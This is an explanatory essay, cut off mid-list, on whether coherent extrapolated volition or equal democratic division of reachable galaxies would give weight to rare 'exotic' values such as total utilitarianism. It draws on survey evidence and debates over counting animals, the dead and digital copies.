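# Do diverse human values all receive weight in coherent extrapolated volition or democratic aggregation?

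## The claim, and what it means for a value to be represented

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. An AI with this goal would work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that, rather than carry out its makers' moral opinions or simply obey people's requests. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) described these conditions as ones in which people know more, think faster, are more the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together". The AI would act on the resulting wishes so far as they "cohere rather than interfere".

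Extrapolation is the step from what someone asks for to what they would ask for if they knew more. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he said and left him without a diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. The step from box A to box B is small, and Fred would agree with it at once. On a question like what to do with a distant galaxy, the step could be so long that Fred would find his extrapolated self's answer incomprehensible.

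Under CEV, a value can influence the AI only through people. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, describes the proposal as "volitional all the way down", meaning that the test of a right answer is what humanity would want, with no separate list of goods that the AI must respect. Yudkowsky held that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online restatement, gives each living person equal weight. But CEV was only meant to be a starting point. The AI would work out what arrangement people want, which might be a constitution, a legislature or a quite different AI. So a value could influence the choice of arrangement and then receive little weight under it.

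Democratic allocation is a looser term. It covers any procedure that divides resources, or decides their use, by giving each person an equal say or an equal share. A town with a spare field can vote on how to use the whole field, or it can give every resident a plot. Some writers have proposed dividing resources beyond Earth in the second way. *Splitting the Sun Equally* sketches a legal right for everyone to the proceeds of a fraction of the Sun, similar to the income Alaskans get from their state's oil. In the epilogue to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, people receive claims on space resources and may sell them. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the rich would then buy up other people's galaxies, and proposes shares that nobody can sell, lease or pledge. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues more generally that the case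 for markets and democracy mostly survives into the far future. In all of these, unlike in CEV, people choose as they are, with whatever they know at the time.

### Mundane and exotic values

The argument comes from *Stratified Utopia*, an essay by Cleo Nardo (2025) about how humanity might divide up the cosmos, posted on the forum LessWrong on 21 October 2025. Nardo places human values between two poles. At the mundane end are values like partying at the weekend, being admired by one's peers and raising children. These values concern familiar people and places, mostly in the near future, and they can be fully satisfied. Nardo tests this by introspection, suggesting that when a person imagines the universe is ten times larger than anyone thought, the part of them that likes parties is not excited.

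Maximising total wellbeing is the standard example at the exotic end. It is linear, meaning that twice the resources would produce twice the value, because they would support twice as many happy lives. It also gives a happy life in another galaxy a trillion years from now as much weight as one next door. A saturating value, by contrast, gains little or nothing from resources beyond some amount. *Stratified Utopia* adds that mundane values depend on whether a thing is made of real atoms or simulated on a computer, and that exotic values may extend to civilisations too far away ever to reach, but its argument depends mostly on how values respond to additional resources and to distance.

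These properties do not always occur together. A believer's attachment to Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges is local, since no number of galaxies would substitute for the place itself. Yet the believer probably wants the site to last for ever, which makes the value long-term without making it linear. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* points out that luxuries have diminishing returns while years of life do not obviously have them, and that a thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one. On this reckoning, the wish to go on living is close to linear, though it is very common. The distinction between "mundane" and "exotic" values therefore does not match the distinction between what most people want and what a few philosophers want.

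The amounts in question are very large. Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that anything leaving Earth today could only ever affect a sphere 16.5 billion light years in radius, because the expansion of space carries more distant galaxies out of reach. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, under 5% of those now observable, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the same horizon at a redshift of about 1.8 (a measure of how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), which agrees with Ord. If ten billion people divided all this equally, each would get about two galaxies, or 100 billion stars on the low estimate.

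Several things could shrink the figure. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth of the matter. Nardo cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity eventually runs into expanding alien civilisations and ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Ord also assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted recent observations to a simple model in which the dark energy driving the expansion has lately been weakening. Given that model and its priors, he found a 93.8% probability that the energy has a negative minimum, in which case the expansion would eventually reverse and the universe would collapse. Ord's limits would then need recalculating.

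The exact number of galaxies hardly matters here, because one is already far more than anyone could need to enjoy their weekends, raise children and have their friends' esteem, while a total utilitarian could use any number of them.

### The population diversity claim

Nardo's forecast, which the essay gives about a 5% chance, is that mundane values get the region around Earth and exotic values get the rest of the cosmos. This requires the two kinds of value to have comparable influence when the cosmos is divided. One reason given for expecting comparable influence is "population diversity", meaning that humanity includes people with mundane values as well as effective altruists (who try to do the most good they can with their money and time), longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) and utilitarians (who judge outcomes by total wellbeing). According to the essay, this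 diversity "ensures both value types receive consideration" in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

The essay applies this only to CEV, but it is natural to think the same of democratic procedures. Utilitarians can vote like everyone else, and they would get a share if the stars were divided equally.

Nardo does not rely heavily on the claim, which takes up two sentences and supports a premise given even odds. The essay then lists what could go wrong, beginning with the case where one value dominates all the others and takes everything. In Nardo's account, a value dominates a market by starting with most of the wealth, a war by strategic advantage, and CEV by "consideration". Consideration in this sense comes in amounts. Read strictly, the diversity claim ensures that neither value gets zero consideration, whereas the forecast needs the two amounts to be comparable. A population with one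 utilitarian in every ten million people would satisfy the claim but fall far short of what the forecast requires.

### Five senses of "represented"

Much depends, then, on what a value gets when a procedure "represents" it. The word covers at least five different things.

In the weakest sense, a value is represented if the procedure considers it. A procedure can consider a value and still give it no weight, as another of Yudkowsky's stories about Fred illustrates. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his true motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. It therefore leaves the killing out of his volition, so his wish gets no weight even though the AI considered it carefully.

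A person has positive weight if their gains count toward the choice, even when they don't change it. Many rules for combining preferences score each option by adding up what every person would gain from it, multiplied by that person's weight, and then pick the option with the highest score. Suppose ten people each have a weight of 1. Nine of them gain 1 from option A and nothing from option B, and the tenth gains 5 from B and nothing from A. Option A wins by 9 to 5, and it would also have won without the tenth person. If the tenth person stood to gain 10, B would win. Under a rule like this, unlike a plain majority vote, strong preferences can make up for small numbers, provided somebody can measure their strength on a common scale. Arbital describes a much worse case, in which 90% of extrapolated humanity want a world where they may own artificial people as slaves. They would gain so much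 from it that the strong objections of the other 10% fail to stop them, even though everyone in that 10% has full and equal weight.

A value can change the outcome if the procedure would have done something different without the people who hold it. On a weaker reading, the value only has to be able to tip the balance under some possible pattern of other people's preferences. Nearly every voter in every election meets this weaker standard, but may still lose every time. Arbital suggests that most people would have little to gain from hurting animals once a superintelligence had met their needs, so a small minority strongly opposed to it should be decisive in preventing it. If that is right, the minority has real power over what everyone else may do with their resources, but no resources need go to things its members would like to build, such as sanctuaries for wild animals.

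A value receives a share when some fraction of the resources is used to promote it. For a linear value, that fraction equals the fraction of its maximum possible satisfaction that it achieves. A total utilitarian with one ten-billionth of the reachable universe would own about 100 billion stars, but would achieve only one ten-billionth of what was possible by utilitarian standards. If utilitarians made up 1% of humanity and pooled their shares, they would achieve 1%. Someone with purely mundane values could satisfy them completely with the same share as a single utilitarian.

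But that neighbour's good fortune depends on getting the right resources. In the discussion below the essay, Nardo mentions people who would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others who would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were demolished to make way for it. Either group could receive half the galaxies and still lack what it cared about.

The fifth sense is getting most of what one wants, which is probably the sense that matters to most people. Someone can be represented in this sense without having all of the other four. Animals are an example. Arbital argues against extrapolating their wishes, partly because those might turn out very strange, and leaves their protection to the humans who care about them. If enough humans do care, animals may live very well without any vote. A small sect could likewise get most of what it wants because its hopes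 for the future happen to match the majority's. A good result for a value is therefore poor evidence that the procedure gave that value any weight.

### People and types of value

CEV and democratic allocation both count people, while the population diversity claim is about types of value. A claim about types of value doesn't automatically carry over to people, because one person usually holds several values, some more mundane and some more exotic. *Stratified Utopia* opens by describing its author's mix of values, which includes parties and total wellbeing, and supposes that most people's values are mixed in the same way.

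Suppose a procedure could directly measure how much each value matters to each person. The weight of a type of value would then be the sum, over everyone, of each person's weight multiplied by the fraction of their concern that belongs to that type. In a made-up example, everyone has equal weight, 1% of people care only about exotic values, and the other 99% give nine-tenths of their concern to mundane values and one-tenth to exotic ones. Exotic values then get 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 11% of the total weight, and about nine-tenths of that comes from people nobody would call longtermists. If the same people instead each cast one vote between a mundane plan and an exotic one, the 99% follow the larger part of their concern and the exotic plan gets 1%. If such mixed values really are this common, the fate of exotic values may depend less on the presence of a few thousand committed effective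 altruists than on whether the procedure can register everyone else's minor concerns.

A procedure could also represent types directly, for example by giving each moral outlook one seat in a council regardless of how many people share it. That would greatly help rare values, but somebody would have to decide what counts as one outlook. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* predicts that the distant galaxies would be divided among many contending longtermist values, because many people who care about happy beings on a vast scale would refuse to give most of the stars to projects without such beings. If "mundane" values have one seat, "exotic" values would get one of two seats if they counted as a single type, but five of six if they were split into five. Counting people instead avoids this problem, although it is hard to decide which people to count.

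Conversely, a procedure can represent a person fully and still drop one of that person's values. Fred keeps his whole vote even if the procedure drops his hatred of Steve. Most people will approve of that in Fred's case, but they may feel differently about a religious person who would lose their faith if they knew more.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument from diversity to representation has four premises:

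1. Each type of value has holders among the people whom the procedure counts.
2. The value survives extrapolation, so that its holders (or enough other people) would still have it after learning more and thinking longer.
3. The rule for combining preferences turns the number and conviction of those holders into influence over the result.
4. That influence yields what the holders value.

The first premise surely holds for broad types, since there are utilitarians and there are people who like parties. The later premises depend on how many of them there are, which is a separate question.

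Premise 2 applies to CEV but hardly at all to a vote held tomorrow. It could fail because attachment to a sacred place dissolves as people learn more physics, or because people abandon total utilitarianism after another thousand years of argument. Extrapolation might also fail to settle anything. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should support human flourishing in many forms, differs from CEV in not assuming that flourishing has a coherent endpoint.

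If the first two premises hold, a value has holders whom the procedure counts, so it gets at least some weight. For the value to have influence, the third premise must hold too, and this is where the word "ensures" is hardest to justify. Yudkowsky himself wrote that if extrapolated humanity split into blocs of 80% and 20%, the larger might vote to disenfranchise the smaller, and he called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

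The fourth premise covers the two remaining senses, a share of resources and the satisfaction that share brings, and it has very different implications for saturating and linear values. Someone with saturating values needs only a modest amount of what they value. For someone with linear values, the loss is proportional to the resources they don't get, so equal shares can leave the first person content and the second with almost nothing of what they hoped for.

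## How many people hold utilitarian, longtermist and other unusual values

If each of the world's roughly 8 billion people got an equal share of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, a group making up one in a million people (about 8,000) would get about 20,000 galaxies, and a group making up one per cent (80 million) would get 200 million. It therefore matters a good deal which of these shares is closer to the share of people with exotic values. Survey evidence only partly resolves this, because most surveys use American samples and the share of people who seem to hold such values falls from over half to almost nobody as the test gets stricter.

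### Liking effective altruism and acting on it

Few Americans have heard of effective altruism. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 and weighted the results to match the adult population. It estimated that 12% would select effective altruism from a list of terms as one they had heard of. But 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up, and only 5% claimed to have heard of longtermism. When asked to explain effective altruism in their own words, only 1–2% showed at least a loose grasp of it, and under 1% passed a stricter test.

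Many more people like effective altruism once they read about it. Respondents who had not heard of it read a short description of people who use "reasoning and evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good", for instance by comparing what charities achieve per dollar. It also mentioned global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as artificial intelligence. Of these respondents, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. The previous year's figures, from 4,890 adults, were 64% positive and 9% negative (*Pulse 2024*).

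People can easily like this description without wanting to fill a galaxy with happy people. It mentions no personal sacrifice, and anyone who thinks charities should spend their money well could agree with most of it.

*Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* reports a survey of 938 students at New York University (NYU). After reading a one-page introduction to effective altruism (EA), 25% of the students chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale of agreement. The researchers classed 8.8% as very sympathetic because they also wanted to learn more and scored highly on two related psychological scales. Of all the students, 62.8% said they could imagine giving a tenth of their future income to the most effective charities, a figure the researchers call "completely implausible". About 27% said they would like to sign up for a newsletter, but only 2.3% clicked on the link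 to do so, and the newsletter gained at most two subscribers with NYU addresses.

Clicking on a link is a poor test of moral conviction, since many committed people don't want newsletters. Another result from the same survey is stronger evidence. The students read a short text about existential risk, which cited an estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of going extinct this century. Just over half then put the chance at 10% or more, and almost half of those students did not regard reducing the risk as a global priority. A total utilitarian who really believed there was a 10% chance of losing every future generation would almost certainly regard it as one, though these students may only have repeated a number they had just seen.

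### Utilitarian answers to moral questions

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures how far ordinary people lean towards utilitarianism. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern "impartial beneficence", or helping everyone equally even at great personal sacrifice. One of these is that a person must give up a leg if nothing else will save a stranger's life. The other four concern "instrumental harm", such as torturing an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds.

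In two samples of American online workers, with 960 and 282 people, the average scores were 3.6 and 3.5, below the midpoint of 4. Around a quarter of people scored above the midpoint, and only 5% and 4% averaged 5 or higher. Impartial beneficence alone was more popular, with 16% of each sample averaging 5 or higher. In these samples, people who accepted one half of utilitarianism were hardly more likely than anyone else to accept the other half. The correlation between the two halves of the scale was 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in the second, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among 81 people studying or working in moral philosophy, it was 0.75.

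About a quarter of those philosophers called themselves utilitarians of some kind. This is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, because the researchers deliberately recruited through institutes known to lean towards or against utilitarianism.

The second online sample also read a full statement of utilitarianism, including the claim that one's family and friends never count for more than strangers. Average agreement was 2.99 out of 5, almost exactly neutral. The same people then judged cases in which someone declined to do what was best overall, for example by prioritizing their own country when donating to charity. Their average rating was only 2.34 on a scale where 7 meant "very wrong". Caviola and Greene similarly observe in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that utilitarianism has a natural appeal as an abstract ideal, but some of its implications are counter-intuitive.

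Even a very high score would not show that someone had exotic values, because none of the nine statements is about future people or whether it would be good to create more of them. A person could be willing to give a kidney to a stranger and still see no point in settling another galaxy.

### How many happy people are enough?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people judge populations of different sizes. These judgments bear more directly on how people would want galaxies to be used. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, then rated the effect of adding one extremely happy person. The average rating was 5.06 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no difference. On average, then, participants thought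 the extra person made the world better, as total utilitarians do, whereas many philosophers have held that creating a happy person is morally neutral.

Their enthusiasm did not extend to very large populations. In another experiment, about 400 people compared pairs of equally happy civilisations, one ten times larger than the other. They were told that both would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. On a scale where 4 again meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the larger civilisation, the average was 5.12 for ten thousand people versus one thousand, 4.33 for ten million versus one million, and 3.71 for ten billion versus one billion, a slight preference for the smaller civilisation. The median answer for the ideal size was 1.5 million people.

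That figure is uncertain, partly because the instructions left open whether other human populations existed elsewhere, and some participants worried about overcrowding although they had accepted that there would be none. Reinstein summarized two outside evaluations of the work in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, calling it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about the general population. The averages also hide wide disagreement. In an earlier study by the economist Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, 46% of participants thought that "many more" than ten billion people with excellent lives would be better than ten billion. A large minority may therefore want the population to grow well beyond its current size.

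Wanting a larger happy population is a much weaker condition than valuing it linearly. Suppose Anna values a population of *n* happy people at *n*, and Ben values it at *n* / (*n* + 1,000,000). Both think every additional happy person makes the world better, so they would answer a question about adding one person the same way. But a population of ten billion already gives Ben 99.99% of the maximum value he could get, while Anna would value twenty billion twice as much. To tell them apart, a researcher could offer each a choice between one galaxy full of happy people for certain and a one in ten chance of twenty such galaxies. Anna would take the gamble and Ben would take the single galaxy. A researcher can't tell which of them a respondent resembles just from the respondent's agreement with effective altruism or with the claim that future people matter.

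The results of the civilisation experiment were different for suffering. People who compared two unhappy civilisations preferred the smaller one, and their preference grew stronger as the populations rose, with the average answer falling from 3.04 for populations in the thousands to 2.32 for populations in the billions. The wish to prevent suffering on a vast scale may be the closest thing in ordinary morality to an exotic value, and someone with that wish might prefer distant galaxies to stay empty.

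### Scope neglect

Scope neglect is the tendency to ignore the size of a problem when judging how much it matters. In one study, people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

People may care about each bird but be unable to picture the larger numbers. If so, surveys understate linear values, and someone who grasped the numbers would pay far more for the largest flock. Alternatively, people may want to do *something* for birds, and a modest payment satisfies that wish however many birds there are. Their value would then saturate, and the survey would have measured it correctly.

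We can't tell from the bird study which reading is right, because people tend to overlook size when they judge each case separately. The civilisation experiment is more informative, since participants saw both numbers side by side and still turned against the larger population at the top of the range. At least some of them seem to think that beyond some point a larger population is no better, though further reflection might change their minds.

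Nardo raises a related doubt about people's apparent indifference to the size of the universe. People think about the universe abstractly, but their everyday values respond to concrete choices, so their indifference might not last if someone offered them a galaxy.

### Concern for future generations

In *How Much Do We Value Future Generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) report on a 2019 survey of people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most said they cared about future generations, and most were willing in principle to accept a lower standard of living for their sake, but not all of them supported policies to limit global warming or national debt. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) report that people generally discount the welfare of future generations, but that a "substantial" number endorse the core principles of longtermism, the first of which is that present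 and future generations deserve equal moral consideration.

Survey questions about future generations are far from measuring concern with other galaxies. In The Conversation (2026), researchers describe two surveys of US adults with 1,000 respondents in total. One group gave their own views on how many future generations society and elected officials should keep in mind, and on how far into the future people still deserve moral concern. A different group guessed what the average American would say. Even an answer of a hundred generations would cover only about 2,500 years, while a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would take about 2.5 million years, or some 100,000 generations, to reach the Andromeda galaxy.

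People's guesses about how much others care about future generations matter mainly for democratic procedures. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) raises the possibility that people underestimate their fellow citizens' concern and are therefore discouraged from acting together. If so, a vote could show less support for the far future than voters privately feel.

Answers also change with how the issue is presented. In five studies with 3,876 Americans, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) found that drawing attention to the connections between people across time led participants to extend their concern to more future generations, so no single figure should be treated as the fixed number of longtermists. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) treat longtermist beliefs as related to utilitarianism and effective altruism but distinct from them. Some people will hold two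 or three of these outlooks at once, so adding the percentages together would count those people more than once.

### Head counts

The table converts some of these shares into numbers of people by assuming, unrealistically, that everyone in the world would respond as the American samples did.

| Test | People tested | Share | Same share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked a short description of effective altruism | US adults who had not heard of it (Rethink Priorities) | 57% | 4.6 billion |
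| Agreed strongly with a one-page introduction | NYU students | 25% | 2 billion |
| Averaged 5 or more on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | US online workers | 4–5% | 320–400 million |
| Could loosely explain effective altruism | US adults (Rethink Priorities) | 1–2% | 80–160 million |
| Subscribed to a newsletter about it | NYU students | at most 0.2% | 16 million |

Committed effective altruists are much rarer than any of these rows suggests. A commenter on the NYU survey guessed that about 1,000 people under 30 from the top 40 English-speaking universities were already highly engaged, and that about 8,000 could become so if 5% of highly sympathetic students were willing and able to take major action. These rough guesses cover one age group and one kind of university, and they leave out anybody who reached similar values through Buddhism, Christianity or private thought. Still, they suggest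 that the committed core is closer to one in a million than to one in a hundred.

### People who hold both kinds of value

The diversity claim looks stronger if it relies on the exotic part of everyone else's mixed values. Nardo uses such mixtures to argue that an autocrat dividing the cosmos would probably give weight to both kinds of value, but they matter at least as much when a procedure counts billions of people. If 8,000 committed utilitarians each contributed one unit of exotic concern, the rest of humanity, about 8 billion people, would match them by devoting one-millionth of their own concern to exotic values. If they devoted one-thousandth, they would contribute 8 million units, a thousand times as much as the utilitarians.

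In some arrangements even that fraction hardly matters. Suppose a man owns two galaxies and cares almost entirely about his family, his friends and his football team. One solar system is more than enough for all of that. If he also has a faint wish for there to be more happy people, and the wish never saturates, he may as well spend the rest of his galaxies on it, since he has no competing use for them. How he spends most of his galaxies then depends on whether he has any linear value at all, however weak.

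This argument's weak point is its assumption that he has no other plans for the surplus. He might want to live for billions of years, or to leave the stars untouched because he loves wild places. He might want more galaxies than his neighbour, although Nardo expects status to depend more on the price of what people own than on the number of stars. Or, like the participants who preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, he might dislike the idea of filling the space. If his faint wish is to prevent suffering, he and a total utilitarian would disagree about what to do with the galaxies.

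On balance, mixed values support the diversity claim better than the existence of committed utilitarians does, because many more people could have them. But there is little evidence that ordinary people hold linear values, even weakly. The surveys mostly show that people are kind to strangers and approve of effective charities, which would also be likely if their concern for others saturated early.

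### Values that surveys miss

Surveys almost always miss very rare values. A random sample of 5,600 people has only about a 0.6% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up one in a million. A 95% chance would require surveying about 3 million people. Mistaken answers are a further problem, because for a rare enough value, the people who report it by mistake will outnumber those who hold it. In the NYU survey, 14.7% of students called themselves members of the effective altruism community, twice the 7.4% who could say clearly what effective altruism was.

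Broad questions also hide differences within common values. International studies such as the World Values Survey ask how important religion and family are in people's lives. The two sides in the dispute over the Temple Mount could both answer "very important" and would then look identical in the data. The same is true of any attachment to a particular shrine, valley or language. A national survey might find that most people love their home without recording which places they mean, even though a local value depends on the specific place.

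Researchers also have to think of a value before they can ask about it. Someone writing a questionnaire for the general public is unlikely to think of some of the exotic values on Nardo's list, such as concern for civilisations that humans could never reach. Surveys miss some people too. Online panels of Americans leave out a herder without internet access whose deepest commitment is to her ancestors' grazing land, and she may also be missing from the data that companies use to train AI systems.

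## Whose values are counted, and how much each person counts

CEV would give a herder without internet access as much weight as any of the researchers who built the AI, and would give her animals none. Somebody has to decide whether people count equally and whether animals count at all before the AI begins working out what anyone wants. Those decisions could change the weight of a value far more than a few percentage points in a survey would.

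Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three choices: whom to count (standing), how to find out what each of them values (measurement), and how to combine the answers (aggregation). Baum argues that designers must settle all three at the start and can't "let the AI figure it out". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites Baum and agrees that procedures for adding up people's views seem unable to settle these questions themselves.

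A vote on who may vote requires an electorate that has already been chosen. In Baum's example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. In a village of 40 landowners and 60 tenants who all want a say, the landowners may well keep the vote to themselves if only they decide who may vote. If all 100 villagers decide, the tenants will use their majority to keep the vote too. Each electorate approves of itself, so its approval is no evidence that it was the right one to start with. Similarly, the people in CEV's extrapolation base (the beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates and counts) could later decide to include others, but those others would have no say in that decision.

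How values are measured matters especially for exotic values. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses, in which the annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity. Even at 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today. Different methods can also give different results for the same person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that studied her driving and an AI that asked for her opinions would reach opposite conclusions about what she values. Almost nobody has been able to act on a wish about distant galaxies, so an AI that relied on behaviour would probably miss most such wishes.

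### Why CEV would count only living humans

Arbital defends counting all living humans against several wider proposals, one of which would add all mammals. If mammals do deserve to be included, it argues, people's extrapolated selves will realise this and can give animals whatever protection or votes they deserve. But if mammals don't, including them from the start could make the mistake permanent. Animals with strange enough wishes might also outvote humans and choose to become god-emperors ruling over other, suffering animals.

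Arbital acknowledges that the AI's builders could use the arguments for excluding animals to exclude the rest of humanity too. Other people's extrapolated wishes might also contain something horrible, and if counting everyone is right, the builders' own extrapolated selves could work that out. The case for including all humans but not animals therefore rests mostly on avoiding conflict. Unlike animals, humans fund the project, allow it to proceed and get angry at people who try to take over the world. Many humans care little about animals, but those who do care can use part of their own influence to protect them.

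The dead can't protest either, but according to Arbital, a supermajority of extrapolated living people could still choose to include someone like the physicist Leo Szilard if they thought it fair. Arbital treats intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe in much the same way, adding that many might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's.

Leaving out the dead excludes more than 100 billion people, over ten times the number alive now. Nearly all of them died before anyone had formulated utilitarianism. Counting them would probably give much more weight to religious and ancestral commitments, unless extrapolation changed their minds.

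The argument about keeping the peace would, on its own, also exclude some living people, since newborn babies, like cows, can't object to an AI project. Arbital nevertheless includes young children and uncontacted tribes. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems more like being a "jerk" than ignoring the dead, and that these people will live in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might also take offence, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of humanity, according to Baum. But many animals are also powerless and will live in the future that the AI shapes.

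### Moret's case for counting all sentient beings

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences. This would include animals and any digital minds (sentient computer programs that people might one day create). Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because a chance of harming someone is worse than no chance.

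Moret's main premise is that beings outside the extrapolation base get only as much protection as those inside it want to give them. Two imaginary versions of CEV illustrate the danger, one counting only men and the other only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Few people would accept leaving women out on the grounds that men, after enough thought, might care about women's interests as much as their own.

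Moret adds that humans are less likely to care properly about other species than about one another. They already inflict immense suffering on farmed animals for taste, and if men had treated women that way, a men-only CEV would look far more dangerous. Moret's last premise concerns how much suffering could result. People might spread wild animals to other planets because they love nature, or run simulations full of suffering minds. Digital minds would be easy to copy, and wild animal populations can persist, and suffer, for millions of years without anyone maintaining them.

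The evidence from farming is weaker than it looks, because it concerns people who want cheap meat and rarely see how it is produced. CEV would give them full knowledge, and a superintelligence could make meat without animals. Still, Moret's argument requires only a modest chance that human concern would fall short, and that chance is hard to rule out.

Moret answers the worry about alien wishes by pointing out that the victims would have votes too. If some extrapolated predators wanted a world full of prey, the prey's wish to avoid agony would count heavily against it. This answers Arbital's example of god-emperors well, provided the procedure weighs how strongly each being wants something. It is less reassuring about everything else humans care about. Chickens alone outnumber people by at least three to one, and if every animal had a full vote, humans could end up in a world with little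 suffering but without their shrines, languages or football.

Some unusual values would lose influence, and others could gain it. If one person in a million were a total utilitarian, total utilitarians would become an even smaller minority. But someone who mainly wanted to prevent suffering on a vast scale could have billions of allies.

Moret accepts that trying to implement the proposal could be a mistake. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. Pressing for animals' inclusion could also provoke a backlash from people who prefer ordinary CEV, which could leave animals worse off.

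### Humans as proxies

If animals have no votes, humans have to speak for them. Baum calls this measurement by proxy and thinks it may be the only way to count beings whom nobody can question or observe, such as people who don't exist yet.

Proxies are most reliable when they want the same things as those they represent. Baum thinks excluding children might not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. People who eat meat have a conflict of interest when they speak for farm animals, though technology could remove it. A similar conflict could last longer with digital minds. If digital minds do valuable work, or if people enjoy simulated worlds that contain them, even very rich humans may have reasons not to ask whether those minds are suffering.

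Future people are harder to represent because the decision affects whether they will exist. Baum considers a case in which an AI counts only humans, most of whom would rather stay human than become enhanced "posthumans". (In one poll, most Americans opposed a range of enhancements.) If the AI follows that preference, no posthumans will exist to object. Likewise, the extra happy people whom total utilitarians would like to create can't object if they are never created. Their advocates can argue that these lives would be good but can't report what these people want, since which people will exist depends on the decision.

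Moret proposes counting every being that exists at a given moment and adding new ones as they appear. An AI told to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted could meet that goal by creating vast numbers of minds with trivially easy wishes. Under Moret's rule, the beings already counted decide which minds to create, knowing that the new ones will also get votes.

People who act as proxies for animals also have less influence left for their own plans. Suppose Maria and Tom have one vote each, and Maria uses half of hers for animals while Tom uses all of his for his own plans. Tom's plans then get twice as much support as Maria's own plans. Arbital regards this as fair because the programmers have no special reason to side with Maria over people who don't share her concern. Moret would object that the animals have claims of their own, so their protection shouldn't depend on Maria's generosity.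 Either way, if the weight is divided equally among humans, the interests of billions of animals get only as much as their human advocates give them from their own shares.

### Making copies to win the vote

Digital minds raise a further problem because they can multiply quickly. Baum notes that if AIs had standing, they could be numerous enough to outweigh everyone else. He thinks excluding them for that reason alone would arguably be unjust, and compares it to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

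Humans might be able to multiply in the same way. In a thought experiment by Wei Dai, a villain learns that an AI will soon carry out CEV with equal weight for every human. He scans his brain into a computer program and makes a trillion copies. He gives each copy a slightly different experience in case identical copies count as one person. The copies are still similar enough to be compressed to fit on the storage he has. If the AI counts every copy, the other 8 billion people have about 0.8% of the total weight.

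Counting all copies of a person as one, as *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* suggests for shares of space, would stop the villain from gaining votes by making copies. But after two copies have lived apart for a century, with different friends and opinions, it would be odd to make them share a vote because they have the same childhood memories.

Another option is to give less weight to minds that closely resemble others. This would give rare values more influence, but people who share a common way of life could reasonably object that they no longer had equal votes. Weighting minds by how much computation they use would remove the advantage of storing a trillion copies that hardly ever run, but would favour whoever could afford the most computers.

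The simplest safeguard against copying is to count only people who were alive on some date before it became possible. Nobody born later would get a vote, and the date would be somewhat arbitrary, because some groups had already been growing faster than others for centuries.

Copying is an extreme case of a wider problem, which is that people can alter a population's diversity before its values are counted. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that people could bias an AI by changing the society whose values it follows, including through fertility policy or genocide. Equal weight makes this tempting, since a faction can increase its share by raising loyal children or killing its opponents.

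### Heads, contribution and power

People who agree about who counts may still disagree about how much. A commenter on Arbital illustrates this with five imaginary people:

- Alice wants equal weight for each living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow current influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to count all humans who have ever lived.
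- Evelyn, who has many children, wants to give weight to future generations.

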